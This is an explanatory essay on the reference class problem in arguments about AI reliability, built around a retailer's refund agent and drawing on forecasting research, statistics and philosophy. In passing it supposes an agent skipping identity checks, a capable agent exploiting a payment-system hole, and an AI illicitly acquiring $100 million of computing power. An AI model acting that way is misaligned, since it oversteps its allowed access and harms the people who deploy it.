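# Choosing reference classes in arguments about the reliability of advanced AI

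## What a reference class is and what reliability means

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone uses to predict a new one. Insurers and engineers routinely use reference classes, and much of the disagreement about whether advanced AI will be reliable also relies on them. The people arguing pick something that resembles an AI system in some respect and infer from its history how often the AI will go wrong.

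Suppose a retailer plans to let an AI agent issue refunds. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and either sends the money or declines. Three managers disagree about the plan. The first remembers that the company's automated phone line and self-service returns kiosk annoyed customers until the company scrapped them, and she expects the same to happen with the agent. The second replies that the checkout's payment software is very complex and almost never loses a transaction. The third thinks neither comparison is relevant. He says the people at the refund desk already misread policies and have bad days, but the desk still works well because it has spending limits, spot checks and a supervisor.

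The managers seem to be talking about different things, but they are all making the same argument:

1. Members of class C fail at rate r.
2. This system belongs to C.
3. So expect this system to fail at about r.

The target case is the system that the argument's conclusion is about. One can challenge the argument by questioning the failure rate it uses for the reference class. For example, the manager who brings up the phone line and the kiosk remembers two cases but hasn't counted how often automation fails, and she may have forgotten the automation that worked, since nobody complains about it.

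Membership is harder to dispute here, because the agent is automation, is software and does a clerk's job. But these three classes have different rates. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it is quite general. The estimated chance that a particular aircraft will crash depends on whether one counts crashes among all aircraft, aircraft of that make, or aircraft that one airline has flown in the last ten years.

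There is also a premise that the managers leave unstated, which is that the target will work under conditions like those in which the class earned its record. Payment software receives amounts and card numbers in fixed fields, while the refund agent will receive rambling emails. The clerks' good record comes from clerks *with* a supervisor. If the company dismisses the supervisor along with the clerks, r may be perfectly accurate and the agent may belong to the class in every other respect, and the conclusion still doesn't follow. (That wouldn't show that the agent will fail often. It would only leave the forecast without support.)

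### Base rates, priors and the two views

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years, and Kahneman's team took eight.

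The teams that Fox recalled are the reference class. The 40 percent is a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in the class. The two-year estimate is an inside view, which is a prediction made from the details and mechanisms of the case itself. Here those were the outline of the book and the time the first chapters had taken. A smaller example comes from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Someone who can do a fifth of a project each day predicts that it will take five days. If they recall finishing every earlier project just before its deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, they predict thirty days instead.

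Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in his own case "surely a fluke" and doesn't offer it as evidence for the method. He defends the method on general grounds, saying that it shows roughly where the answer lies *if* the reference class is properly chosen. That choice was fairly easy for textbook teams, but most of the dispute about the refund agent is over which class to use.

A base rate is a starting point. Kahneman gives the example of a woman about whom we know only that she lives in New York City. The best guess of her height is the average for women there, and we guess higher if we learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. A prior is the probability someone assigns before taking the target's own record into account. A car insurer has to use a prior to set a new driver's first premium, and bases it on the claims of other drivers of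 the same age. Later premiums can reflect the driver's own accidents. Base rates often supply priors, but a prior is a judgment about the present case, so someone who accepts the base rate as a fact about past cases can still choose a different prior if they think the class fits badly.

An analogy is a comparison with one or a few cases, too few or too loosely similar to yield a base rate. "My neighbor's restaurant closed within a year" is an analogy, whereas the share of restaurants in the city that close within a year is a base rate. Analogies can suggest *how* something might go wrong. The phone line and the kiosk may well hold a lesson about customers with unusual requests, but they can't give us a number for r.

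The term "outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, which is predicting a case from the distribution of outcomes in a class of similar past cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced it together with "inside view". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces over-optimistic forecasts to decision makers who treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* also lists several later meanings, such as taking account of what other people believe, but this looser usage is now disputed.

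### What a claim of reliability has to contain

All three managers are making claims about failure without defining it. Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without a defined failure, over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and evidence.

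Whether an AI agent has failed can depend on how failure is defined. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear failure, in which an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. At least two of those answers are wrong, whatever the policy requires. In a less clear case from the same paper, an agent is told never to process a refund above $500 without a supervisor and always to verify the caller's identity. It skips the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real account holder. A manager who counts only lost money would record a success, since nobody lost any. Rabanser and colleagues record a violation, because an impostor could use the same gap. Definitions can also differ when an unsure agent passes the request to a human. Pan and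 colleagues count that as reliable behavior, but a company that bought the agent to reduce its refund staff might not.

Measured reliability also depends on whether one counts errors or failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) follows older engineering practice in separating an error, which is a deviation in the system's state, from a failure, which is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. An agent that sends a malformed query to the order database, notices, and sends a correct one has made an error without failing. An agent that discloses another customer's address has failed even if it issues the correct refund.

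Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and environment that the claim covers. A test on polite messages in English, run against last month's order system, is evidence only about those conditions. According to Pan and colleagues, the evidence holds only while conditions stay materially the same. If the company changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

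To turn a count of failures into a failure rate, we need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, such as hours, miles or tasks. Pan and colleagues compare reports from four companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The reports list disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode, not crashes. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, while Zoox had 58. But Waymo had the lowest rate of the four, 0.083 per thousand miles, and Zoox had the highest, 0.593, about seven times Waymo's. Similarly, a manager who compares the agent's error log with the clerks' complaints file, without asking how many refunds each handled, could get the ranking backwards. Collections of AI incidents show what kinds of failure happen, but they don't give a rate because they lack a measure of exposure.

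Frequency also has to be kept separate from severity. A common measure of risk multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity. Suppose one agent makes a $10 mistake on one request in a hundred, and another makes a $1,000 mistake on one in ten thousand. Both cost the company ten cents per request on average. The first agent fails far more often, but a single mistake by the second might cause someone serious financial trouble. The failure rate alone is therefore misleading here, and so, to a lesser degree, is the product. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason, which is that an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, and a good record on minor faults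 doesn't show that an aircraft meets it.

### Failures per what?

The managers' rates also come in different units. People who cite failed automation are usually counting abandoned projects. Payment software's record is measured in transactions, and the refund desk's might be measured in complaints per month. These rates have to be converted before they can be compared with an agent's error rate per step, and the conversion can completely change the result of the comparison.

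If a task has N steps that must all go right, and each goes right independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^N. A 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time if p is 99%, and about 90% of the time if p is 99.9%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

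Wang and colleagues note that with 99% reliability per step, an agent has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. So "right 99% of the time" could describe an excellent agent or a useless one, depending on whether the 99% is per step or per refund. Even at 99% per refund, a company that handles 10,000 refund requests a day would have a hundred failures daily.

Real steps are not independent, so multiplying their success rates can give a very inaccurate estimate for the whole task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models jobs in simulated business software, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, multiplying the single-job success rates predicted the result almost exactly. For chains of 20, it predicted 41% success, but the actual rate was 74%. For GPT-5.5, the predicted rate was 35% and the actual rate was 73%. Part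 of the gap comes from the grading, which checks the last job and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so a mistake elsewhere in the chain may not lower the score. The gap probably also arises because a model that copes with the early jobs in a given system tends to cope with the later ones.

Dependence between steps can also work against the agent. Wang and colleagues cite an older result in which GPT-4 eventually succeeded in editing code 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks might explain some of that drop, since they make both the first failure and the next more likely. Reliability also depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from errors. In Wang and colleagues' toy model, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. With no recovery, about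 a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent makes errors at the same rate but has a 25% chance per step of catching and repairing them, about six in ten survive.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed something close to the independent-steps picture for real agents. He used data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, based on the time a human would need. A constant chance of failure per minute of task fitted the data reasonably well. Ord gave the idea up in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that the chance of failing per minute falls as a task proceeds. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the constant rate implies, and worse on short ones. Two curves that fit the data about equally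 well differ twentyfold on how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability, and Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty is a problem for arguments about refunds, where 99% is roughly the minimum reliability one would want.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law. It adds that the alternative is no more favorable, because runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course. The formula is still useful for checking units, but it is weak evidence, in either direction, about how a particular agent will do on a long task.

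### Three claims that disputants run together

The managers could agree on what counts as a failure, under what conditions, and per what unit, and still misunderstand each other. "AI will be reliable" can mean that today's models do routine work dependably, that a future model will do so, or that no catastrophic failure will ever occur.

The claim about today's routine work is the easiest to match with a reference class, because the system and its job are both known. Clerks who handle the same requests under the same policy are a sensible comparison. The claim is also modest, since the agent only has to meet the standard the company already accepts. If the clerks get one refund in fifty wrong, an agent that gets one in a hundred wrong is dependable by that standard, provided its mistakes are no larger.

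A claim about a future model needs a different kind of reference class. The model doesn't exist yet, so we have to predict how the failure rate will change. The relevant past cases are *successions of systems*, meaning technologies whose early versions failed often, together with what happened to the later versions. The failure rate of current frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) gives a starting level for that forecast, but doesn't show how the rate will change. A kiosk that the company scrapped and never improved provides neither the starting level nor evidence of how the rate will change.

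The claim that no catastrophe will ever occur differs in kind from a claim of high reliability, because a single catastrophe refutes it and it covers unlimited use. If each task carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a million tasks would bring at least one with a probability of about 63%, and at any fixed rate above zero the probability approaches certainty as use continues. For the claim to hold, the rate would have to keep falling quickly. Ten thousand refunds processed without error provide almost no evidence that it will. The record of a refund desk whose worst possible day costs a few thousand dollars is also uninformative, because it would contain no catastrophes however well or badly the desk performed.

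People treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. An optimist may show that agents handle routine requests well and conclude that worry about disasters is misplaced. One terrible incident does refute the claim that there will never be any, but a pessimist may also take it to show that agents can't be trusted with routine requests. The retailer might reasonably use the refund desk's record to decide whether to switch its agent on this quarter, but that record is very weak evidence about what a far more capable successor would do with access to the company's bank accounts.

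## Deciding whether a class fits

The refund agent belongs to all three managers' classes, so the managers need a reason other than membership to prefer one class to another. Philosophers and statisticians have looked for such a reason since the nineteenth century and have found several partial answers.

### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with a man he called John Smith. To estimate Smith's chance of living another eleven years, we look up how many men like him lived that long. But Smith belongs to indefinitely many classes, such as fifty-year-olds, Englishmen, and people with tuberculosis, and looking at him more closely only reveals more of them.

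Venn thought the problem was mild when the classes nest, as with men, Englishmen, and Englishmen of fifty. Each narrower class resembles Smith more closely, so we keep narrowing until too few cases remain. The problem is much worse when the classes only partly overlap. In Venn's invented example, the climate of Madeira harms nine in ten English people who move there but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, yet they support opposite conclusions about whether Smith, who belongs to both classes, should go. In practice we would follow the tuberculosis figure because a man's lungs matter more to his health than his birthplace does, but that is causal knowledge we can't get from either figure.

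Venn also noticed that the rate for a mixed class depends on the mix. An insurer could cover Smith at either rate and break even over many customers, but only until people with tuberculosis realized they could get better terms by declaring it. They would then leave the English pool, and its death rate would rise. The same could happen at the refund desk if the agent takes the easy requests and leaves the hard ones to the clerks. The clerks' error rate will rise even though no clerk has become worse at the job.

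The best-known advice comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1949 recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) reviews the objections. One is that we often can't say which class is narrower. Men who weigh over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other. Another is that if we care only about narrowness, we end up with a class of one.

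An American court more or less did that in *United States v. Shonubi*. Customs officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total weight he had smuggled. The trial court multiplied 427.7 by eight, which treats Shonubi as his own reference class, and an appeals court rejected the result for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts carried by 117 Nigerian smugglers whom officers had caught at JFK between his first and last known trips. Critics asked why the class wasn't all smugglers at JFK, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using toll collectors as the class would presumably have given a much lower estimate.

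Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, proposed dividing a class only by features that change the rate. A feature C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A when P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | A). We should then use the broadest homogeneous class, which is Salmon's term for a class that no relevant feature divides further. In Smith's case, we would ignore hair color but take tuberculosis into account. No finite set of data can show that a class is homogeneous, because the requirement covers every possible way of dividing it.

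Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises not only for people who think that probabilities are frequencies but also for versions of the other main interpretations, including the one on which probabilities are degrees of belief. A manager who says that 5% is how confident she feels still has to decide which facts about the agent her confidence should reflect, and different facts will lead her to different numbers. Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On this view, there is a chance that Smith reaches 61 *given that* he is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but there need not also be a chance that he reaches 61 independent of any such description.

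### Answers from statistics

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, previewed a more practical answer for courts: treat the choice of class as a choice of statistical model. Each feature that might define a class becomes a variable in the model, and statisticians already have methods for choosing among models. A model with too few variables leaves out things that matter, while one with many variables and few cases can overfit, meaning that it fits those cases closely but predicts new ones badly. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied that data mining already had suitable tools for picking out the features that help with prediction. Both proposals need a good supply of past cases with recorded outcomes.

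Buchholz thinks deep neural networks can sometimes avoid the trade-off because they can use very many features without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert disagree in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (2025), pointing out that equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same person.

Their own answer separates one prediction from many. For the single case they use a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class, and there seems to be no way to choose. (Taken exactly, these numbers do settle the matter. If Alfred hadn't paid, nine other scouts and two other Canadians would have, which makes eleven payers. So he paid. The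 way the classes overlap turns out to be more informative than any of the three rates.)

Disagreements between models are easier to resolve when the models make thousands of predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted, and for one large group of patients the first model predicts 30% and the second 10%. Whatever the true rate is, at least one of the models is wrong by ten points or more. The hospital can look up what happened to patients like these and correct that model for the group, which makes it more accurate overall. It then looks for another group on which the models disagree. Each correction removes some of a limited amount of error, so the process eventually stops, and by then the models give similar predictions for almost all patients. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 records would be enough to bring two reasonably good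 models within five points of each other on 95% of patients.

This would work for the retailer, which processes thousands of refunds a day and can check them, but not for a question that comes up only once. The proof also holds only if the records and the new cases come from the same population, so it doesn't cover a hospital whose patients have changed, or a retailer whose customers have learned how to trick the agent.

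Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a problem. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Individual cases have no true probability for the method to get wrong. We can instead want a method to be calibrated, meaning that its predictions add up to the number of events that occur. If the retailer's forecasts for a thousand requests add up to 20 errors and 20 errors occur, the forecasts are calibrated on that batch, even if nobody could have said which requests would go wrong. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so the retailer should choose a method it expects to be calibrated on the set it cares about, such as all of this quarter's refunds or only those above $500.

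Höltgen's account deals fairly well with the metaphysical puzzle. But a person judging an argument about AI still has to ask why a method should be calibrated on cases that haven't happened yet. Höltgen's answer is that it has been calibrated on *similar* cases, so the person still has to judge which cases are similar. Höltgen also grants that when we face only a few very serious decisions, it is too much to assume that our predictions will be calibrated on so small a set.

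### Narrow or broad

Reichenbach's advice leaves open how much statistical reliability to give up for a closer match. Suppose a broad class contains 10,000 cases and 500 failures, and a narrow class, whose members closely resemble the target, contains 20 cases and one failure. Both give a failure rate of 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4% for the broad class and from about 0.1% to 25% for the narrow one. The narrow class is therefore consistent with a system that fails about once in a thousand cases and with one that fails a quarter of the time.

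The broad interval is misleading in a different way, because it covers only sampling error. It estimates the broad class's failure rate very precisely but doesn't account for how far the target's rate differs from it. If the target fails 15% of the time, a hundred thousand more cases from the broad class would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

We can calculate how much the broad class must differ from the target before the narrow class gives a better estimate. We assume that the broad class has a rate of 5% and that the narrow class matches the target perfectly, then compare the average squared error of the two estimates.

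| Narrow class | Its 95% interval | Broad class is the better guide if the target's true rate is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 20 | 0.1% to 25% | between 2% and 12% |
| 10 failures in 200 | 2.4% to 9% | between 3.7% and 6.8% |
| 100 failures in 2,000 | 4% to 6% | between 4.5% and 5.5% |

With only 20 close matches, the broad class is the better guide even for a target that fails twice as often as its members do. With 2,000, the broad class has almost nothing to add. So "your class is too broad" is a weak objection when the critic's own class has a dozen members, unless there is some reason to expect a large difference. (One can also use both classes at once, which a later section takes up.)

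### Four tests and a rule

The difficulties above suggest four questions to ask about a proposed class, in this order:

1. Do its members fail through the same mechanism that would make the target fail?
2. Did they build up their record under the target's operating conditions?
3. Are there enough of them, with known exposure?
4. Do subgroups of the class have similar outcomes?

Mechanism is the first thing to compare, because more data can't make up for a mismatch in mechanism. In Smith's case, we trusted the tuberculosis figure because the climate would help or harm him through his lungs. Payment software mostly fails through coding errors and lost connections, while a refund agent can also fail by misreading an email, so even a billion card transactions provide no evidence about misread emails. When a class shares only some of the target's mechanisms, it can still supply a failure rate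 for those.

If a reference class matches the case in mechanism but not in conditions, we can often tell whether its error rate will be too high or too low. For example, a record from supervised clerks probably understates the error rate of unsupervised ones. It can still serve as a lower bound, but anyone who uses it this way should say so.

The question about numbers is Reichenbach's demand for reliable statistics, and the table above shows what happens when a class fails to meet it. The estimate still has some value, but its interval may be too wide to support a conclusion. If the exposure is unknown, we can't calculate a rate.

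Checking subgroups is a rough version of Salmon's homogeneity. Nobody can test every possible division of a class, but we can test the divisions that someone has reason to suspect have different failure rates. If a class has a 5% failure rate because half its members fail 1% of the time and half fail 9% of the time, 5% describes neither half. We should find out which half the target resembles, and if we can't, we should give the range of 1% to 9%.

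Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has also proposed treating an argument as an analogy rather than an outside view if the target differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. His reason is that the outside view has done well when people predicted another case of the same kind, such as how late this year's Christmas presents will be, based on how late they were in earlier years. (The next section covers the experiments.) He distinguishes this from picking five historical events that ended the same way and arguing that a sixth belongs with them.

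The rule is useful, but there is no agreed measure of difference, and a disputant can easily satisfy it by making the class more varied. An AI agent stands out much less among "technologies", which already include toasters and airliners, than among payment systems. Asking the subgroup question reveals the problem, since toasters and airliners don't have similar failure rates.

### An example with buses

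Suppose a bus company in a town with cold winters is about to buy 60 electric buses of a new model. It wants to know how many will break down on the road, with passengers aboard, in their first year. All the figures here are invented.

The company's engineer starts with the region's diesel buses, which had breakdowns in 500 of 10,000 recorded bus-years, or 5%. The depot manager prefers a closer match. A neighboring company ran 20 electric buses from the same maker for a year, and one broke down. That is also 5%, so the engineer and the manager feel fairly sure of the number and expect about three breakdowns.

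The diesel class covers only some of the ways the new buses can fail. Of the 500 breakdowns, 300 started in the engine, gearbox or fuel system, and the new buses have none of these parts, or at least none that fail in the same way. The other 200 involved doors, brakes, steering and tires. The diesel record supports a rate of 2% for those faults but provides no evidence about batteries. The neighbor's buses do match the new ones in how they fail, but there are only 20 of them, and their agreement with the diesel class was a coincidence.

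So the engineer looks for a class in between, and finds national records for 2,000 bus-years of electric buses from several makers, with 80 breakdowns. The rate is 4%, with a narrow interval. But most of those buses run in places with mild winters, and the company knows that cold weakens batteries. She splits the records by climate:

| Electric buses | Bus-years | Years with a breakdown | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
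| Mild winters | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| Cold winters | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The cold-winter subgroup passes all four tests about as well as any class will, and its 95% interval is roughly 7.5% to 13%. The company should plan for about six breakdowns rather than three. The first class the engineer tried had by far the most data, but its interval of 4.6% to 5.4% excluded the better estimate, while the data from the neighbor's 20 buses were consistent with that estimate.

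The new model seems to differ from the buses in the national records by about as much as those buses differ from one another in maker, battery and age, so it satisfies Yudkowsky's rule. If the company were buying the first buses ever to run on some new fuel, it could use the same records only as an analogy for everything except the doors and brakes.

### Whether extinction from AI has a class

The best-known argument that a reference class is missing concerns estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think a forecaster can justify such an estimate to a skeptic only with past cases, a trusted theory, or personal judgment backed by a track record. They argue that all three fail here.

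Narayanan and Kapoor place predictions on a spectrum according to how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind past ones. For a coin toss the resemblance is nearly perfect. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might change by about 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is accurate enough to set a premium. The resemblance is weaker for geopolitical events, where the choice of class is much less clear, and weaker still for extinction from AI. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as classes for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Of the four tests, the proposed classes fail the one on mechanism, so there is no need to count their members.

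A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are reliable either, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

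One reply is that almost anything looks unique if you describe it closely enough. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so by 2015, but Tetlock says one could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. This is a good answer to the claim that an unprecedented event can't have a class, but it doesn't show that every such event has a good one. Failed negotiations and forced conversions involve the same sorts of governments, banks and voters that would have decided the Greek case, while the extinction of the dodo has much less in common with the loss of control over an AI system.

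Another reply is that probabilities are worth stating even where no class fits. People make claims about the future anyway, and a word like "negligible" means different things to different readers. A number can be compared with other numbers and revised as events unfold, and whoever gave it can be held accountable. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a reasonable defense of forecasting, but it doesn't really answer the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise but object to governments restricting people based on numbers that nobody can justify. Moreover, the Ukraine forecasts improved because troop movements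 and diplomacy supplied new evidence every week.

The LessWrong essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) examines that difference and attributes the problem more to the evidence than to the missing reference class. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same number given the available evidence. An asteroid strike that would wipe us out has a canonical probability, although no human has seen one, because routine observation of orbits bears directly on it. With AI, an optimist and a pessimist may both expect the years before a catastrophe to look normal. Suppose the optimist starts at 1% and the pessimist at 20%, and the pessimist's theory gave a 99% chance that this year would pass without disaster. If it does, the pessimist drops only to about 19.8%, and the optimist hardly moves. They can even update in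 opposite directions on the same evidence. If a new model finds many security holes, one of them may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than control, and the other that governments will finally act.

The essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on what seeing it would mean. Its example is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million of computing power on its own. Ordinary data could then begin to distinguish between the theories. The essay overstates its case in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change anyone's mind. That follows only if the pessimist's theory predicted a thousand safe years, and most pessimists expect trouble much sooner. But the claim seems right over a few years, and it explains why the lack of a reference class matters so much for extinction, where evidence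 may not correct a bad prior soon enough.

### Failures frequent enough to count

The argument about extinction has very little bearing on ordinary reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", and routine mistakes by an AI agent are near the end of their spectrum where car accidents fall. These mistakes happen often and their causes are mostly familiar, so past mistakes are evidence about future ones.

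Suppose the retailer's managers disagree about whether the agent will err at the clerks' rate, say 2%, or at the payment software's rate, say one in 10,000. They could run a trial and have someone check the agent's first 500 decisions. They should find about ten errors if the rate is 2%, and most likely none if it is one in 10,000. The choice of class therefore matters mainly before the trial, when the managers decide whether to risk it and how closely to watch the agent.

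The choice of reference class matters for longer when a failure is rarer, because its rate takes longer to measure directly. If one class puts the rate of a serious failure, such as the agent paying a fraudster a very large sum, at one in a million requests and another puts it at one in a hundred million, then even at the higher rate, a 95% chance of seeing one such failure would require about three million requests. At 10,000 requests a day, that is 300 days, and the company will probably have changed the model before then. A claim about serious failures may therefore rest on its reference class for as long as anyone uses the system, which is a good reason to be stricter about mechanism and conditions for these failures than for routine errors.

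Earlier models are a fair reference class for the failures that a future model will share with them, such as misreading emails and skipping identity checks, once we allow for the trend from one model to the next. But a more capable model may also fail in ways that its predecessors couldn't. For example, an agent too weak to find a hole in a company's payment system can't exploit one, so its clean record is no evidence about whether an agent that can find one would exploit it.

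## What forecasting research says about choosing a class

The four tests of fit rest on reasoning about examples. Psychologists and management researchers have also measured how well people forecast with reference classes. Most of their studies compare forecasts that use a class with forecasts that don't. They provide much less evidence about which class to use, the question the retailer's managers disagree about.

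### The planning fallacy

Kahneman's team expected to finish its textbook in two years but took eight. This is an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a difficult task will take, or what it will cost, even when one knows that most similar tasks ran late or over budget. Even Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, wrote down much the same estimate as everyone else, then recalled how long other teams had taken. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly weaker than the others. In Joseph Walker's interview *Daniel Kahneman*, Kahneman says the correct forecast was evident at the time, "but idiotically, I didn't act on it".

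People may also ignore a base rate they have been given. *The outside view*, a chapter from an online text on decision making, describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004) on treatments for an invented disease. Participants knew how often each treatment worked and also read a story about a patient who had received it. When the story was happy, 90% chose a treatment that worked 90% of the time. When it was unhappy, only 39% did, and the rest chose an alternative that worked half the time. When a treatment worked only 30% of the time, 78% of participants chose it after a happy story and 7% after an unhappy one.

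So even if someone showed the manager good statistics on automation, she might not change her mind, because her memories of the phone line and the kiosk could easily outweigh them.

### Flyvbjerg's method for large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford, has collected the records of many large construction projects. According to *The outside view*, he found that costs typically exceeded forecasts by 44% for railways, 33% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Planners also overestimated demand for rail projects by 51%. He proposes correcting a new estimate using the record of similar projects. In the simplest version, a planner who expects a railway to cost $1 billion adds the typical 44% and budgets $1.44 billion.

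Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, and Kahneman set out a fuller procedure in 2003, using the example of a studio that wants to predict a new film's ticket sales:

1. Choose a reference class, such as recent films in the same genre with similar actors and budgets. It should be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes. In the example, the films sold $40 million of tickets on average, 10% sold less than $2 million, and 5% sold more than $120 million.
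3. Guess where the new film falls in that distribution. The studio guesses $95 million.
4. Estimate how closely such guesses have matched results in the past, as a correlation between 0 and 1. The studio settles on 0.6.
5. Move the guess toward the class average, and move it further if the correlation is low.

Lovallo and Kahneman get the arithmetic of the last step wrong. They calculate 95 + 0.6 × (40 − 95), which gives $62 million. With that formula, a studio whose guesses were perfect would have to abandon its guess and predict the average, while a studio whose guesses were worthless would keep its guess unchanged. The calculation should start from the average: 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or $73 million. (This assumes that guesses vary about as much as actual sales do.)

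For the first step, choosing a class, Lovallo and Kahneman give the example of a company that plans to make olefins, a common type of industrial chemical, in a plant that uses a new process. They suggest that the company may do better to look at other chemical plants that used a new process when they opened than at the obvious class, existing olefin plants, because the new process may affect the outcome more than the product does. This is much the same idea as comparing mechanisms first. The retailer would look at how other new systems did in their first year, and not only at software that issues refunds. But Lovallo and Kahneman offer the suggestion as a judgment about one example and don't test it.

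*Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management*, in the magazine strategy+business, reports that Britain's Treasury and Department for Transport require infrastructure forecasts to use data from past projects, and that Denmark and Switzerland have similar rules. These rules show that officials find the general method credible, but not that it is accurate. The overrun figures don't show that either, because they measure how wrong the *uncorrected* estimates were. Testing the method would require comparing corrected estimates with the final costs of projects that weren't in the database. The correction might also change behavior, since a contractor who knows that the budget includes an extra 44% has less reason to economize.

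The figures show how much the choice of class matters in a fairly easy case. An underground railway is both a railway and a tunnel, so a $1 billion estimate becomes $1.44 billion if the planner classes the project as a railway, or $1.33 billion if the planner classes it as a tunnel. A planner who budgets for a tunnel will be $110 million short if railway is the right class. But both corrections raise the estimate, and if the new project overruns like past ones, either corrected figure will be much closer to the final cost than the original.

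### Many cases against a few, and weighting by similarity

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) ran two tests of this kind of forecasting in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. The first was about private-equity investments, in which a fund buys a stake in a company and hopes to sell it later at a profit. An outside view based on a class of comparable cases performed better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. This result bears fairly directly on the retailer's dispute, because the phone line and the kiosk are the kind of familiar cases that did worse. It supports collecting more cases, but it doesn't show whether they should be cases of automation, software or clerks.

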